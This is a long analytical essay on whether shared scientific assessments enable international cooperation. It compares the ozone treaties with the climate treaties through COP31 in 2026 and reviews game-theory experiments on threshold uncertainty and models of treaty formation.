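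In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. Computer models had not predicted this. Some researchers blamed chlorine, others a change in air circulation or the solar cycle. Because the cause was unsettled, the diplomats left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their formal negotiations.

In August and September 1987 scientists flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. Two weeks later the scientists announced their first results, which showed that ozone was lowest where the air contained the most chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent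 over much of the northern hemisphere since 1969. Governments had therefore promised to halve their use of CFCs before anyone had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole or that the ozone layer was thinning elsewhere.

### How governments tightened the treaty

Under the 1987 terms, industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years. The Soviet Union could count the output of factories it was still building toward its 1986 level. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years, using a new scientific assessment. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption could tighten the limits for every member, including those that had voted no.

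| Year | State of the science | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A plausible theory, with no confirmed loss | Vienna Convention: research and exchange of data, but no limits |
| 1987 | Antarctic hole observed, cause in dispute | Montreal Protocol: halve the use of CFCs |
| 1990 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause; losses found in the north | London: end the use of CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | Losses found in spring and summer too | Copenhagen: end the use of CFCs by 1996 |

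These dates are good evidence that firmer science can deepen cooperation already under way. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Three weeks later, after the northern ozone losses became public, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The British government had resisted deep cuts in 1987, but in 1989 Margaret Thatcher hosted a conference in London to promote them.

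### Did the experts make the treaty possible?

Haas thought so. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, another article in his 1992 special issue, described an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Its members worked in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose director, Mostafa Tolba, pressed governments for a treaty. Haas pointed out that governments with such people inside them, above all the United States and the Nordic countries, asked for cuts early. The governments of Britain, France and Japan, where the community had little access, took positions closer to those of their chemical companies.

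In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited scientists with raising the alarm and working closely with diplomats, but he was most struck that governments accepted real costs to avert dangers nobody had proved. The preamble to the protocol calls its limits "precautionary measures". Benedick also described how little the two main sides trusted each other's motives. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and that Washington was using the ozone scare to help them take over the market.

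The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the science did not point to any particular policy, and that much depended on who presented it and how. Advocates and opponents of controls cited the same assessments. Because forecasts of ozone loss were unreliable, EPA officials instead calculated how far emissions would have to fall to stop chlorine from accumulating. The answer was about 85 percent, and the calculation was little more than arithmetic. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise between the Americans, who wanted to go nearly to zero, and the Europeans, who preferred a freeze or a much smaller cut. Litfin also doubted that the diplomats had ignored the Antarctic hole. They kept it out of the discussions, but it alarmed them and made precaution sound reasonable.

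Litfin's version fits the events of 1987 best, but scientists still mattered. Nobody would have negotiated over CFCs if Molina and Rowland had not worked out what happened to them. Governments needed experts to identify the danger, but did not need them to agree on how large it was. Industry's interests could also explain the differences Haas found between countries. American companies had lost most of the spray-can market when the United States banned CFCs from it in 1978. They feared that Congress would impose more controls at home, and they wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. European companies, which exported much of their output, had more to lose. In most of these countries, scientists' access to government and the interests of industry would therefore have led to the same policy, and a handful of cases is too few to separate their effects.

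### Substitutes, benefits and trade restrictions

The treaty also suited the Americans economically. CFCs earned DuPont only about 2 percent of its revenue, and in 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1987, cheap propellants could already replace CFCs in spray cans, but refrigerators and electronics cleaning still needed new chemicals or processes. The treaty's limits gave companies a reason to finish developing these, which made later cuts cheaper.

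The EPA estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars by 2165, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about 21 billion. The estimated benefits were more than 1 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs alone. Sunstein's 2007 paper, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares these figures with an economists' estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States 325 billion dollars and bring it benefits worth 12 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to lives saved far in the future, but the gap between the two treaties is so wide that even large errors would not close it.

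Other countries had less to gain, and any of them could have benefited from a healthier ozone layer while selling CFCs to the rest. The treaty discouraged such free riding by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. They also agreed to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, which threatened exporters of electronics. The treaty would take effect only when at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no country risked restricting CFCs alone.

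The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how the trade restrictions worked. A country that stays out of such a treaty loses little trade while few others belong, and it still benefits from the members' restraint. Once most of its customers have joined, staying out costs more than joining. This turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country does best to join if enough others do. The restrictions alone were not enough to bring in China and India. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the industrial countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay poorer members' extra costs.

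Downs and colleagues fairly criticize the protocol's 1987 terms as shallow, but their criticism applies much less to the later terms, which ended the use of CFCs in countries that had been planning to increase it. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that it would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. No one can know whether production would have grown for that long without a treaty, but the companies expected growth.

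Governments could also catch cheats. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Similar monitoring from abroad could not have detected a Soviet germ laboratory. For the ozone agreement, scientists could check whether members were complying even if governments disagreed about how bad the danger was.

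### What the climate panel said, and what governments signed

Governments set up the climate panel, the IPCC, in 1988. In its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that emissions would strengthen the natural greenhouse effect. It was not yet certain that they had noticeably warmed the planet, because the warming so far was about as large as natural variation. With each later assessment, the panel became more confident that emissions were warming the planet.

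| Year | The panel on human influence | The negotiations that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection "not likely for a decade or more" | 1992: framework convention, without binding limits |
| 1995 | A "discernible" influence | 1997: Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for industrial countries |
| 2001 | "Likely" the cause of most recent warming | 2001: the United States rejects Kyoto |
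| 2007 | "Very likely" | 2009: Copenhagen Accord, with voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" the dominant cause | 2015: Paris Agreement, in which each country sets its own target |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | 2026: the United States leaves the Paris Agreement |

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Developing countries accepted no limits. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on such terms. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, partly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990. Russia had to do almost nothing to meet its target. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, this cooperation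 was shallow, although the limits were binding.

The Copenhagen conference of 2009 was supposed to replace Kyoto with a treaty that covered everyone. In the conference's last hours, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short accord. The accord set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and invited countries to submit pledges. Several governments objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. In Paris in 2015, nearly all governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Every country must submit a target and report on it, but no country has to meet its target. In the final hours, American officials insisted that the text say industrial countries "should", not "shall", adopt economy-wide targets, because a binding duty would have required the Senate's approval.

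As the panel became more certain, governments moved from binding limits to voluntary ones. But Kyoto limited a shrinking share of the world's emissions, while Paris collected pledges for almost all of them, so Paris was not simply weaker. Neither agreement stopped emissions from growing. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, or about 50 percent in total, and have risen by 0.8 percent a year since 2016.

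### Where climate cooperation stands in late 2026

Each year UNEP compares what countries have pledged with what the Paris goals require. The edition of 21 October 2026 concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a significant margin. On the most ambitious path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions in 2035 to be 45 percent below the 2025 level. The pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent if all were kept. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives the 2035 shortfall as 16 billion tonnes a year, compared with 58.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025. Even staying below 2°C would take 6 billion tonnes of cuts beyond those pledged.

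Warming will reach about 2.8°C by 2100 if governments continue their current policies and 2.6°C if they keep their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The difference between policies and pledges shrank this year, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

The United States has left or is leaving all three parts of the international climate system that it helped to build. A depositary notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), sets the US exit from the Paris Agreement for 27 January 2026. The country had previously left in November 2020 and returned three months later under President Joe Biden. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that on 27 February 2026 it gave notice of leaving the framework convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. That exit takes effect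 a year later, so the United States is still a party. The Trump administration said in January that it would quit 66 international bodies, including the climate panel, according to Paraíba Informa's *Sair da Convenção do Clima “é gol contra” dos EUA, diz Stiell* (2026).

The American government has rejected the science as well as the treaties. The EPA has reversed its own finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, and the government had UNEP print a statement that it does not endorse the emissions report's analysis or conclusions (Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026)). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70 percent of the total increase among countries whose emissions grew (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026)). But no other country has followed, as André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided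 over the 2025 climate conference, told reporters in November (Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026)).

The 2026 conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Türkiye, and ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. Delegates adopted several dozen decisions on narrower subjects, such as the rules for carbon markets and for a fund that helps poor countries adapt. The main text, the Antalya Pact, failed even though its draft accepted the science. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C and that the remaining room for emissions was shrinking fast. It did not mention a move away from fossil fuels, which governments had endorsed in 2023, and it promoted carbon capture technology. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the text, according to Mail & Guardian's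 *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

The participants disagree about who was to blame. Turkish officials said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the Europeans then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, blamed rich countries for holding back money. It noted that governments pledged about 50 million dollars to the adaptation fund, which needs at least 1.2 billion for 2026–2029, and reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia had blocked a separate decision on cutting emissions (Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). None of these disputes was about whether humans are warming the planet.

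### How certainty changes the quarrel

Zuhad Hai's 2025 study helps to explain why. Hai examined how governments negotiated 574 statements in six of the panel's summaries, three from its 2013–14 assessment and three from its 2021–23 assessment. He used published reports of the meetings to record whether each government asked to change the scientists' draft of a statement, defended it, or did neither. He then estimated the positions of 86 countries on a single scale, assuming that a government defends statements close to its own position and tries to change those far from it.

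Hai then compared these positions with each country's total emissions and its political alignment, measured by how far its votes in the UN General Assembly support a world order led by the United States. Political alignment explained 48 percent of the variation in positions, and emissions explained 13 percent. Emissions should have explained more if the main dispute had been between large polluters and the countries that suffer from their pollution. The United States and other countries that industrialised early were at one end, India and other newer industrial powers were at the other, and there were large polluters on both sides.

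In his explanation, large polluters share an interest in stressing uncertainty because it can shrink the total burden. When the evidence is certain, they can no longer do this, so each has more reason to argue about its share. Countries that industrialised early want the summaries to mention how fast emissions are growing in China and India, while China and India want them to mention who has emitted most since the industrial revolution. Both facts are true, and each implies that someone else should bear more of the burden. On this view, greater certainty shifts the political fight from the science to how the burden is divided.

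To test this, Hai gave every pair of countries a score for each statement: 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they did not interact. Countries far apart politically had lower scores on average, but this gap was smaller for statements that the panel itself rated as less certain. For each standard deviation of political distance, the score falls by about 0.24 on the most certain statements and by about 0.15 on the least certain. The interaction between uncertainty and political distance is positive in his table, at about 0.03. His text calls it negative, apparently by mistake, because only a positive value fits his conclusion.

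Those are small numbers on a scale of 200 points, mainly because most pairs of countries say nothing to each other about most statements. The United States and Saudi Arabia, for example, agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22. Hai estimates that such a pair would have about two fewer disagreements if the science went from least to most certain. He calls the result "only suggestive" and his evidence "mixed", since he had also expected large and small polluters to clash over uncertain science and found no sign that they did.

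The scale may also hide some of the conflict between polluters and vulnerable countries. Small countries often send only a few delegates, who cannot speak on every line, and their silence puts them in the middle of the scale whatever they think. Hai also had no summaries from the 1990s, when the science was really uncertain, so he had to infer the effect of doubt from the few doubts that remained in 2013 and later. The 48 percent finding is much firmer than his claim about certainty, though the quarrels over finance in Antalya are what one would expect if he is right.

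The bargaining over the summaries affects later negotiations. In December 2023, the Emirati president of that year's climate conference claimed there was "no science" behind calls to phase out fossil fuels. His spokesperson said he was quoting the science, a defence that was possible partly because producers had kept the phase-out wording out of the panel's summary.

### Does climate change show that a shared assessment is not enough?

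Climate change can test whether a shared assessment of a danger is enough to make rivals cooperate deeply. The present failure proves little, because the American government now rejects the assessment. The better test is the years when it accepted it, roughly 2009 to 2016 and 2021 to 2024. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together and called climate change one of the greatest threats facing humanity. In August 2021 American and Chinese delegates were among those who approved the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". Each government accepted the same account and knew that the other did, which is as close to a shared assessment as rivals usually come. Their promises still fell far short of what that account implied was needed. The claim that a shared assessment is sufficient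 for strong cooperation is therefore false, at least in its plain form.

A defender could reply that the assessment was never secure. Other governments had seen the United States abandon Kyoto, and they could reasonably doubt that a president who accepted the science would be followed by another who did. That doubt probably made everyone more cautious. But it can't explain why the European Union, Japan, China and India, whose governments accepted the science throughout, also promised less than they thought the world needed.

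Some defenders say that cooperation would have been weaker still without the consensus. Before Paris, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, and it is now heading for about 2.8°C, according to PBS's *Climate fighting efforts have barely moved the needle, UN report finds*. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies this year and found that many had cut emissions. Governments would hardly have adopted such policies if scientists had not persuaded them that carbon dioxide was a problem. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreements. Solar panels became cheap faster than almost anyone predicted, largely because China built enormous factories to make them, for industrial as well as environmental reasons. The defenders are probably right, but they are defending the claim that a shared assessment makes cooperation likelier or deeper, and they concede that it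 is not sufficient.

Others reply that governments agree about warming but not about its costs, or about who should bear them, so they have never really shared an assessment. This is a serious point about costs, because any assessment of a danger includes how bad it would be, and the physics does not settle that. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern called for much faster cuts than the American economist William Nordhaus recommended, though both accepted the panel's physics. They differed mainly over how much weight to give people who will live a century or more from now. Governments also expect different amounts of damage at home. Russia may gain farmland and ice-free ports, while the Marshall Islands may disappear. In laboratory experiments, players also contribute less to preventing a shared disaster when they don't know where the threshold for it lies.

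The point about shares is weaker. Deciding who should pay is part of choosing a remedy, not of understanding the danger. If governments count as sharing an assessment only once they have divided the burden, the claim that they must agree first becomes true by definition, because dividing the burden is most of what a treaty is for. The point also does little to support the view that experts must first bring rivals together, since atmospheric scientists have no special authority on how much India should pay for warming caused by British coal.

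Ozone and climate differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that doubt helps cooperation or that certainty harms it. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, while CFCs were a small business that a few companies dominated. Climate agreements also have no equivalent of Montreal's trade restrictions. In 2026 the European Union began to charge a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, but it acted alone, and China and India oppose the measure.

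But governments have dealt with one group of greenhouse gases under the ozone treaty, which allows a fairer comparison. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm ozone, but they warm the planet far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work on phasing them down, and in 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added them to the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, and China by 80 percent by 2045. The limits are binding, the treaty's fund helps poorer members pay for the cuts, and members will restrict trade with non-members from 2033.

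The Kigali amendment addressed climate change and relied on the same science as the Paris Agreement the year before, but the cost of acting and the treaty through which governments acted were different. Substitutes for HFCs existed, and American companies that made them wanted the market. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022.

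## When uncertainty prevents cooperation and when it does not

Governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone knew how much ozone the world would lose. They faced impact uncertainty, meaning they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. Climate negotiators also face threshold uncertainty, meaning they do not know at what point the catastrophe would begin. For instance, nobody knows how much warming would make a large ice sheet collapse. The economist Scott Barrett and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg tested both kinds of uncertainty in games that students played for money. Groups coped easily with not knowing the size of the loss, but they nearly always failed when they did not know the threshold.

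### Two games

Suppose two countries share a polluted lake. A cleanup by either country costs that country 3 and is worth 2 to each of them. If both clean up, each gains 4 and pays 3, which leaves 1. If only one does, it loses 1 while its neighbour gains 2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each country does better by not cleaning up, whatever the other does, so neither cleans up and both end up with 0.

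Now suppose that the lake will also die, at a cost of 5 to each country, unless both clean up.

| One country's payoff | If its neighbour cleans up | If its neighbour does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma: clean up | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoners' dilemma: do nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Coordination game: clean up | 1 | −6 |
| Coordination game: do nothing | −3 | −5 |

A country now does better by cleaning up if it expects its neighbour to do the same, but it still does nothing if it expects its neighbour to do nothing. This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, outcomes that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries clean up, and in the other, neither does. Both countries prefer the clean lake.

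Promises are more credible in a coordination game than in a prisoners' dilemma. In the prisoners' dilemma, a government gains by breaking a promise to clean up, so its neighbour has no reason to believe it. In the coordination game, a government has good reason to keep its promise if its neighbour believes it. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make cooperation possible between countries that would otherwise cheat each other, provided they know enough about the catastrophe.

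### The experiment with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could put up to twenty poker chips into a common pot. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. The instructions did not mention climate change.

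Without the catastrophe, the game would have been a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip cost €0.10 and brought the group €0.50, but returned only €0.05 to the student who bought it. The catastrophe was a loss of €15 for every student if the pot held too few chips.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Ten others knew the threshold, but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Another ten knew the loss, but only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. The last ten knew only the two ranges. Where a number was uncertain, a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed, and every value in the range was equally likely. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

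| Threshold | Loss | Average total proposed | Average total paid in | Groups that escaped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Two groups failed when the threshold was known, and in each a single student had paid far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of the twenty groups paid enough to have any chance of avoiding the danger. The highest chance was 20 percent, and all four groups lost when the wheel was spun.

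Students who knew the threshold used their pledges to tell the others what they would do, and 98 percent paid at least what they had pledged. Most students who did not know it said they had pledged to encourage the others, and about four fifths then paid less than they had pledged. About half of the students who knew the threshold said they had strongly trusted the others to keep their pledges, compared with about a tenth of those who did not know it. But when Barrett and Dannenberg asked whether they trusted people in general, all four sets of students gave similar answers. The students lost trust in each other because of the game. Distrust between governments may also come partly from the problem they face, though these students were strangers and not enemies.

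### Why the unknown threshold made the difference

With a known threshold of 150, the obvious fair share is 15 chips. A student pays €1 for ten cheap chips and €5 for five expensive ones. A student who gives nothing saves that €6, but the pot falls short, and the student loses €15.75: €15 plus the €0.75 that the missing chips would have returned. Not knowing the size of the loss changes little, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €6 saved.

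When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is certain to be safe only if all ten students buy all twenty of their chips. Each €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe, in which every student loses €15, by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. The ten students together therefore gain €2 from each €1 chip, so the group should buy them all. But a student who leaves out ten of these chips saves €10 and loses only €2 in expectation.

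If every student makes the same calculation and withholds the expensive chips, the pot holds 100 and catastrophe is certain. The cheap chips then no longer protect anyone, and each returns €0.05 for the €0.10 it cost, so a selfish student would withhold those too. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that nobody would contribute. About 30 percent of the students gave nothing, and somewhat more gave ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. People in such experiments usually contribute more than selfishness would predict, but not enough.

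These groups shared an assessment of the danger more fully than any two governments could. The ten students in each group had all read the same instructions and answered test questions about them, and they knew the others had too. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the unknown threshold, their average guesses were close to 150, the middle of the range, so a misunderstanding of the odds does not explain their failure. They agreed that nobody knew where the threshold was, but that agreement did not help them. This is a second reason, besides the climate record, to doubt that a shared assessment is enough for cooperation.

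Students did contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), ten more groups played the same game without a catastrophe. These groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 in the groups that faced a catastrophe at an unknown point. Even with the higher contributions, none of the groups facing a catastrophe avoided it.

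### How much uncertainty is too much

The same sums show how precisely a group must know the threshold. Call the width of the uncertain range w. One more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, so it is worth 15/w + 0.05 to the student who buys it. A dear chip costs €1. A student who expects the others to pay will therefore buy the last chips needed for safety only if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

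which gives a w of about 16 chips at most. If the range is narrower than that, the game is a coordination game. If it is wider, the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 300 new students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They kept the middle of the range at 150 and changed only its width. The top and bottom rows of this table repeat results from 2012.

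| Threshold | Width of the range | Value of a dear chip to its buyer | Chips needed for safety | Average paid in | Groups certain to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | – | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

The six remaining groups in the 145–155 range had a 30 to 80 percent chance of success. They did well given that 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten students, so some had to give more than others. When the range was 140–160, no group reached even 140.

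Cooperation therefore broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted, although they did not test widths close to 16. The students' contributions fell less abruptly than their success. In theory, contributions should drop to nothing as soon as the range is too wide, but they fell gradually as it widened.

The limit of 16 chips holds only for a loss of €15. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would give each student a reason to pay for full protection even if the threshold lay anywhere from 100 to 200. Impact uncertainty did not hurt cooperation in the experiment because every possible loss was large enough to keep the game a coordination game. Players' beliefs about the size of the loss still matter, because a larger expected loss makes up for a more uncertain threshold. Some dangers, possibly including advanced AI, may combine a very uncertain threshold with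 a very large loss, a combination Barrett and Dannenberg did not test.

### Unknown odds and late warnings

The students in these experiments knew the odds, but some in an earlier study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), did not. They played in groups of six. Each player received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account fell short of a threshold at the end, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money. When the players knew that the threshold was €120, all ten groups reached it.

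For the other groups, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240. Some of these groups knew the odds of each value and others did not. In one version, a student in another room had spread fifty balls over a sheet of paper without knowing why, and the pattern determined the odds, which even the experimenters did not know. If the threshold had been €120, four of the twenty groups that knew the odds would have reached it, compared with only one of the twenty that did not know them.

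Groups that did not know the odds also varied more in how much they contributed. In the version with the balls, one group started with €6 in the first round and paid only €26 in total, while another started with €14 and paid €118. Where the odds were unknown, groups that started low mostly stayed low. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early and equal contributions matter most when people know least. They may be right, but a group that starts generously may simply contain more generous people.

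Scientists sometimes learn more about a threshold as it comes closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such information can still help a group that began with little idea of where the threshold was. They ran nearly the same game in Australia, with 240 players and dollars instead of euros. Thirty groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, twenty of them unexpectedly received a narrower range, which was $84 to $156 for ten groups and $108 to $132 for the other ten.

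| What the group knew about the threshold | Average paid in | Average chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The broad warning did not help. The narrow one led groups to pay more in the remaining rounds than groups with no warning. It also seemed to improve their chance of avoiding disaster, from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups of each kind the difference may be due to luck. Paying $22 each would have made the groups with the narrow warning completely safe, but only two of the ten managed it. Most aimed for $120, or $20 each, accepting an even chance of disaster to save $2 a person.

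The groups that never received a warning did better than their 42 percent suggests. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that these groups' best total was about $107, because further protection would have cost more than it was worth, and the groups came close to that total. The groups with the broad warning failed more clearly, because they paid $109 when their best total was $156.

Barrett and Dannenberg do not expect early warnings to save the climate, because warnings may come too late, be false alarms, or never come. They would rather change countries' incentives to cooperate. The ozone treaty did this with trade restrictions. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, did it with a technical standard for oil tankers that became more worthwhile to adopt as more countries adopted it. Neither method requires anyone to know where a threshold lies.

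### When not knowing helps

Some economists think that uncertainty can make agreement easier. People who don't know how a set of rules will affect them have a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions in 1985 and called this ignorance a "veil of uncertainty". The political scientist Oran Young applied the argument to environmental treaties. Charles Kolstad reviewed their work in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003) and found it persuasive, but noted that neither version included a formal model.

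Na and Shin (1998) argued in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them, and that similar countries find it easier to form a treaty. They concluded that better scientific information could leave the world worse off. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) explain and extend Na and Shin's model in a paper with the same title.

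Suppose three countries can each cut pollution, and a cut of y units costs a country y²/2. Each unit that any of them cuts gives one country a gain of 1, another a gain of 2 and the third a gain of 3. Countries that join a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members together, so each member cuts by the sum of the members' gains per unit.

If no country knows which gain it will have, each expects a gain of 2 for every unit cut by any country. In a treaty of all three, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and expects a benefit of 36 at a cost of 18, a net benefit of 18. A country that stays out cuts 2 units while the others cut 4 each. It expects a benefit of 20 at a cost of 2, which is also a net benefit of 18. It gains nothing by leaving, so the treaty can hold.

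If the countries do know their gains, the one that gains 1 gets 18 from the treaty, but its cuts cost it 18, so it is left with nothing. Outside the treaty, it would cut 1 unit while the other two cut 5 each, leaving it with 10.5, so it stays out. The country that gains 2 then does slightly better alone as well, with 10 instead of 9.5, and the treaty collapses. Total cuts fall from 18 units to 6, and the three countries' combined benefit, after costs, falls from 54 to 29. The treaty fails because the first country knows that it has little to gain from joining. Hai's evidence that governments quarrel more over their shares when climate science is firmer fits this model.

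The model has two weak points. In this example, the treaty holds only because an indifferent country joins. The treaty must also last after the countries learn how they will be affected. A country that will gain 1 would then be better off leaving, and a sovereign state can usually leave.

Payments between countries can also support cooperation, as ignorance can. In the example, the three countries would get 10.5, 18 and 22.5 by leaving a full treaty while the other two stayed. These add up to 51, while the treaty is worth 54 to the three together, so the country that gains most could pay the one that gains least to stay and still come out ahead. Finus and Pintassilgo show more generally that such transfers can make knowledge helpful where it would otherwise be harmful. They also find that the case for ignorance depends on uncertainty about who will gain, and has to be qualified if countries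 are unsure only about the size of a gain that is the same for all of them.

Other models give mixed results. In *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (2005), Kolstad measured the difficulty of an agreement by the payments needed to leave no country worse off, and found that uncertainty made agreement easier. But in his 2003 paper, which measured how many countries would join, uncertainty on its own made treaties smaller, and learning could make them larger or smaller. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that it hardly mattered whether they negotiated before or after learning. Boucher and Bramoullé, in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (2010), assumed that countries dislike risk. When countries contribute to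 a shared good, uncertainty tends to lower the effort of those that sign but may lead more countries to sign. When they reduce a shared harm, uncertainty tends to raise the effort of those that sign and lead fewer to sign.

Not knowing who would come out ahead can therefore help rivals cooperate, but nothing in the models suggests that it usually does. Rivals are also likely to have some idea of who would come out ahead. Before the ABM Treaty, Soviet leaders wanted limits on missile defences because they had a good idea that the United States would win a race to build them.

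### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg write that if scientists could identify a climate threshold with certainty, countries "very likely" would set a safe target, pledge their fair shares and keep their word. This goes well beyond what they tested. Their players were students who risked a few euros, made their choices alone and in private, and had no voters, generals or industries to satisfy. Nearly all experiments of this kind use students, so similar results across them do not settle whether governments would behave the same way.

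The players were also equal, so paying 15 chips each was the obvious way to reach a threshold of 150. Countries have no such obvious shares, and much of the climate dispute is about what they should be. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others that comes closer to this problem. The threshold was known, but the software made three of the six players in each group pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three kept their money. The rich players went on paying much less than the poor ones. When players could announce pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups escaped the loss. Inequality therefore need not prevent cooperation, at least between students who can talk to each other.

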